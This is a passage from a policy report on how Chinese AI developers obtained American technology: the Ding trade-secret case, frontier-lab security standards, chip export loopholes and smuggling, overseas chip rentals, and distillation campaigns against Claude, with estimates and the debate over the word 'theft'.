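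Ding's trade-secret convictions stand for now, but he is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Business Today reports that he was sentenced to one day less than 12 months in prison, more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that in October the American government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him.

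The Ding case proves that unpublished American methods have been stolen for a Chinese venture, but not that the Chinese state was behind the theft or that the planned copy of the platform ever worked. Much of the material concerned Google's own hardware, so a startup without similar equipment might have struggled to use it. None of the files described at trial contained model weights, and neither the case nor the two leaks ties a Chinese model to stolen American weights.

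Ding was also a fairly ordinary attacker by RAND's standards. An insider belongs to OC3, two classes below the operations that would require SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the 2025 indictment, without naming him, as an example of the risk from former employees. Several measures at level 3 of their scale are designed to counter this kind of theft, such as alerts for unusual staff behaviour and software that watches for sensitive data leaving the network. If a disorganised engineer could take hundreds of files from Google, a competent intelligence service could presumably take more and leave less evidence. Public cases are therefore a poor guide to the total, because they include only the thefts that somebody detected and chose to prosecute.

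### Security in 2026 and its cost

Laboratories are still preparing for SL5. In March, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of detailed requirements. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants frontier laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. They thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer in the acknowledgements, though this does not imply that either endorses the draft.

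The draft concentrates on measures that take years to arrange, some of which do not yet exist in adequate form. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, the protection of data in memory depends partly on the host computer's main processor, so the AI chip can't fully protect that data if an attacker controls the host. Commercial security designs also tend to leave out physical attacks on the chip. Private companies may be unable to vet staff thoroughly enough without the government's help. Thiergart and colleagues would also put a physical limit on the data leaving the area where weights are kept. Larger transfers would have to go on encrypted disks, which might make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

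The target is still two or three years away, so it would be unwise to assume that any American laboratory could stop a top-priority Chinese operation today. At the other end of the scale, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think it likely that many developers already have the basic protections of levels 1 and 2, or should want them, though this is an informed guess rather than the result of an audit. The levels in between matter most for stopping insiders and routine state espionage, but they are hard to judge from outside because companies can't describe their defences in full without helping attackers.

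The main objection to stricter secrecy is that it slows research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the burden to become noticeable at level 3 and to change how a company works at levels 4 and 5. Level 4 bans Wi-Fi in facilities that handle sensitive methods, along with coding assistants that run on another company's servers. Level 5 bans remote work on those methods and may require staff to live on site. Limiting people's access to each other's work also makes it harder to combine ideas from different fields, which AI researchers often need to do.

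Level 5 would also limit access to people cleared by a single country, such as "cleared U.S. persons". American AI depends heavily on foreign scientists, including the Chinese graduates whom Scharre wants to keep in the United States. A laboratory that excluded them from its most important work would lose some of their contribution and might encourage them to work elsewhere.

The experts in the 2026 study mostly accepted that strong security was necessary and expensive, but they disagreed about whether it was worth the cost for a particular organisation. Those with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered soundproofed and shielded rooms essential for defending against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that the rooms were worth the money. In the 2024 study, Nevo and colleagues found experts similarly split over how many people should have access to weights. Some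 wanted no more than a few dozen, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable.

The balance may change as AI takes over more of the research. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a laboratory close to fully automating AI research. They expect the value of its models to come increasingly from work inside the company rather than from serving customers. Such a laboratory would lose less revenue by keeping its best model offline and have more to lose if someone stole that model.

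## Export-controlled chips and distillation

Chinese developers can get American chips and AI models' answers without stealing them, because American companies sell both. They can buy what American law and the sellers' terms allow, and get some of the rest through smugglers, foreign data centres and false accounts. The debate over how much this matters took its current form in January 2025, when DeepSeek's models set off a fall in American technology stocks.

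### What the $5.6 million paid for

Allen analysed DeepSeek in a CSIS report in March 2025 and in his testimony to the House the following month. The company's paper on V3, its main language model, reported 2,788,000 hours of work by Nvidia H800 chips. At an estimated $2 an hour, that comes to

2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

Allen says it is unfair to compare the $5.576 million with the hundreds of millions that American firms spend. Many commentators made that comparison and decided that AI no longer needed huge numbers of advanced chips. The smaller figure covers only the final, successful run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of text. It leaves out the hundreds of earlier experiments, the later training and the cost of serving users.

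The figure also leaves out the cost of the servers. Allen cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a consulting firm, that DeepSeek and its parent company had spent $1.63 billion on them, nearly 300 times the figure. The firm relied on anonymous industry sources, who said DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including 10,000 H800s. The H800s alone could do the training run's 2,788,000 hours of work in under 12 days, so the run may have used only a small part of DeepSeek's capacity.

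Allen says DeepSeek used some efficiency methods that American firms already knew but had kept secret, and introduced others that were new. The secrecy cannot have delayed DeepSeek much, since Allen rates its January 2025 models as level with the best American models of summer 2024. It also made DeepSeek look more inventive than it was, because the public thought all of its methods were new. American engineers could read about the methods that were new in DeepSeek's papers.

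### A legal chip and many smuggled ones

DeepSeek could buy H800s because of a gap in the October 2022 controls. A chip that exceeded the threshold for processing power remained legal to export if its connections to other chips were slow enough. Officials assumed Nvidia would need years to design such a chip. But Nvidia builds spare capacity into its chips and can switch parts off after manufacture to work around defects. It blew fuses on finished A100s to slow their connections, left their processing power intact, and sold them to China as A800s. The H800 was a version of the newer H100, cut down in the same way.

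Former officials told Allen that the government understood the problem by December 2022. It did not close the gap until October 2023, and Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year to the end of that month. There is no precise figure for how much of that came from the A800 and H800. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, argues that a faster correction would have left DeepSeek with the H20. The H100 has 6.7 times the H20's computing performance. On that ratio alone, V3's final training run would have taken nearly 19 million chip-hours.

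DeepSeek may have had banned chips too. Nobody could legally sell H100s in China, so a company that used them had good reason to hide it. Ben Thompson, an industry analyst, pointed out that many of DeepSeek's methods are ideal for chips with slow connections, which suggests that it did train on H800s. Allen accepts this but says it doesn't rule out other chips.

Smuggling grew quickly once the gap closed. As of October 2023, CNAS's (2023) best published guess was that a few hundred controlled chips, or possibly the low thousands, would reach China that year, with larger operations to follow. Epoch AI, a research group, says that forecast appears to have been right. Allen's industry sources told him that smugglers were moving H100s on a large scale by early 2024. Before an inspection, some copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines to make it look as if the missing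 servers were still there.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS, 2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. The estimate draws on reporting by six news outlets and on 132 listings in Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and likely unreliable.

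The documented cases involve far fewer chips than the median estimate. Grunewald and Fist give values for three of them: orders of $120 million and $103 million, and a Singapore case involving $390 million of servers. The $120 million order was for servers with 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 per chip. At that price, the three cases would total about 12,000 chips, close to the bottom of the range. The rest of the estimate comes from a statistical model that extrapolates from known cases.

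At the median estimate, smuggled chips would have supplied only about 10 percent of the computing power for training that China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1 to 40 percent. Most of that computing power would have come from Huawei's chips and from H20s that Nvidia sold legally. The smuggled share may have risen since April 2025, when Washington also restricted the H20. Grunewald and Fist want Congress to raise the BIS budget from $191 million to $313 million, and want chipmakers to add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China.

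### Chips rented abroad

A company can also use American chips without importing them, by renting time in a data centre in another country. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report in The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Moonshot's Kimi K3.

A BIS rule targeting such rentals took effect on November 19, 2026. It is meant to stop companies from getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Separately, exporters now need licences to send such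 chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to qualifying American-owned buyers.

Cornelißen puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 H100s or 330 of the newer B200s per data centre. A data centre with 750 H100s could repeat V3's final run in about five months:

2,788,000 ÷ 750 ≈ 3,717 hours ≈ 155 days

So a Chinese customer could still train a model of DeepSeek's 2024 class below the threshold, but hardly a flagship of 2026.

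Policy on selling chips to China had moved the other way in January, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200 and equivalent chips, and introduced case-by-case review. Heim and Janet Egan of CNAS have argued for renting instead, in a commentary called *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China*. Renting has one clear advantage for Washington, because the owner of a rented chip can cut the customer off.

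### Chinese-made chips

Allen sees a larger threat in the chips China might make for itself, since American officials can't withhold those. He reported that in early 2025 SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer, had enough Dutch lithography machines to process 85,000 advanced wafers a month, but was short of American tools for etching, depositing and inspecting the layers of a chip. Two other Chinese firms, SiEn and Pensun, had bought such tools legally by telling American suppliers they would make only older kinds of chip. They then sold the tools to SMIC, according to his sources.

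SMIC expected to reach 50,000 wafers a month on its 7-nanometre process by the end of 2025. That would be enough to make millions of Huawei's Ascend 910C AI chips a year if SMIC made nothing else, but Huawei also needs the same production lines for its phones and laptops. Allen thought DeepSeek might help Huawei with another weakness, the poor software for Ascend chips, because DeepSeek's popularity with open-source programmers could draw them to Huawei's system.

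Lin and Heim were less worried about Huawei. They described it as uncompetitive and falling further behind, because its 2022 chip was only 1.2 times as fast as its first while the industry's leaders were tripling performance with each generation. Grunewald and Fist found that Chinese developers had used Chinese chips to train only two of 22 notable models. Allen was writing about the longer term, so these figures don't refute him. But Chinese laboratories still depended heavily on American chips in late 2026, which suggests that Huawei had not yet replaced them.

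### Does scarcity help Chinese engineers?

Some critics say the controls backfired by forcing Chinese companies to become more efficient. DeepSeek's methods for coping with slow connections between chips are good evidence that the controls influenced what its engineers worked on.

Lin and Heim reply that American companies also work constantly on efficiency, though no embargo pushes them to. Scarcity also limits research, because a laboratory with fewer chips can try fewer ideas. If a lack of computing power improved innovation, they argue, small startups would lead the field. They also say critics judged the controls too early, since DeepSeek had bought 10,000 A100s before the restrictions and trained V3 on chips that the first rules allowed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, called the embargo on advanced chips the company's main constraint.

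The comparison with startups is a little simplistic, because small firms also lack money and staff. A stronger argument is that American companies could apply DeepSeek's published improvements to far larger clusters. The controls may well have encouraged particular inventions and still left China less advanced than it would otherwise have been.

### How distillation works

A Chinese developer short of chips can also use distillation to shift some of its computing to an American company's chips. In CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), Daniel Remler and Ben Hayum explain that distillation produces training data on American infrastructure and leaves the developer's own chips free for other uses.

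Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small example of distillation in November 2024, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it replies. They translated the answers with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on these examples, so that it learned to produce similar answers. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is that the answer to one expensive query can be used repeatedly.

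Larger campaigns collect more than answers. Remler and Hayum describe four uses of the stronger model:

- It writes new problems and solutions for the other model to learn from.
- It reveals its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning behind an answer. American developers often hide this, but some prompts can trick a model into showing it.
- It cleans data by finding duplicates and errors in a training set.
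- It grades the other model's attempts at a task, and those grades become the reward in reinforcement learning.

Grading matters most for hard tasks. A simple program can check a sum, but it takes a very capable grader to tell whether a model has correctly converted a large codebase into another programming language.

Distillation does not give the new model the original's weights or all of its abilities. The developer chooses which skills to copy through the questions it asks the original. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Remler and Hayum cite, describes adversarial distillation as a transfer of capabilities without the accompanying safety measures. Those measures tend to get lost because a developer who wants a model that programs better has little reason to train it on the original's refusals.

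### The campaigns against Claude

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of distilling its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude across the three campaigns and found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

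Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that the 16 million exchanges represent 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. Remler and Hayum compare this with the 6.4 billion tokens that, by Epoch AI's estimate, DeepSeek used for one stage of training its R1 reasoning model, in which the model learns to imitate good solutions. A third of the total would be 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, or about 8 to 21 times the R1 data, so they overstate the difference when they write that even a third would be larger "by orders of magnitude". A third would still be a lot of data for this kind of training, although the token count doesn't show how many of the tokens were useful.

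Middlemen make distillation campaigns hard to stop. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, but resellers known as transfer stations buy or steal access and pass requests through servers elsewhere, often in Hong Kong or Singapore. They mix distillation requests with ordinary ones, such as translation and coding. One reseller lists the cost of banned accounts as a normal business expense. A developer can also split its requests among several American cloud companies, so none of them sees the whole campaign.

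Remler and Hayum want American companies to share warning signs through a common database, and they want the government to clarify that this does not breach antitrust or privacy law. They ask the National Security Agency to help identify the people behind the accounts. They recommend export restrictions and criminal investigations targeting the middlemen. They also want the president to use emergency powers to bar American companies from serving designated Chinese developers, followed by full financial sanctions if the distillation continues.

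On June 2, they asked Congress to extend export controls to API access, which BIS did not then treat as covered by export law. Ten days later, in a letter to Anthropic, the Commerce Department treated access to the company's hosted models as an export, so the department may already have more power than they assumed. None of their recommendations would restrict published research.

### The word "theft"

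The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in April 2026. The obvious objection to the word "theft" is that the model's weights stay on the American company's servers, and the customer receives only answers that the company chose to sell. Distillation is not in itself illegal, as AsiaOne notes, and OpenAI sells tools that let customers distil its models for their own use.

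When American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, they used more careful language than the bill's title. They warned that some activities could amount to theft of intellectual property, according to people familiar with the talks. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against conduct that did amount to theft, but made no concrete commitments.

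Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers also build products on Chinese open models. But the Chinese developers published those models' weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic forbids customers to train competing models on Claude without permission.

Remler and Hayum list distillation separately from industrial espionage. They think the middlemen probably break the law in how they get access, since using fraudulent credentials may be wire fraud or a breach of computer crime law. That charge is easier to support than the claim that someone stole a model. It also points to a more useful remedy, because locking up the weights, as RAND's security levels require, does not stop a customer with a false name from querying the model.

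### How much distillation explains

A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and each side has an interest in having its account believed.

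Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to separate the effects of chips and distillation, since nobody outside Moonshot can say how much of the model's skill came from Claude. Anthropic accused Moonshot of distillation five months before K3 came out. In September, two months after the release, US authorities accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, and The Next Web reported that Moonshot was one of six they named. But if The Information is right that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for K3, distillation can't fully explain its skill.

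Remler and Hayum explain that measuring the effect of distillation properly would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't help much either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than in abstract puzzles, but this could be because their developers distilled those skills or because they invested in skills that customers pay for.

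Remler and Hayum therefore rely on indirect evidence. They argue that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market would not spend so much effort on distillation if it didn't help. China's industry for supplying expert training data is relatively undeveloped, which suggests that laboratories get such data elsewhere. Epoch AI also found, in limited tests, that distillation meaningfully improved models on specific benchmarks. The evidence makes a good case that distillation helps but falls well short of showing that it is the main reason the gap narrowed.

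November 2026 was a rough test, because American companies had improved their defences and the government had restricted rented chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, missed its planned release of GLM-5.5 that month. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. Z.ai hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad.

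If these accounts are accurate, both distillation and rented chips were helping leading Chinese laboratories keep pace. But large models are often late for ordinary reasons, and most of Moonshot's delay is forecast and has not yet happened. The laboratories were also adapting. On November 23 Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a newly designed model with 750 billion parameters that the company says matches models with two to three trillion. Moonshot, shut out by OpenAI and Anthropic, had begun to distil models from Google and Meta instead, according to the Reuters account in Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026).
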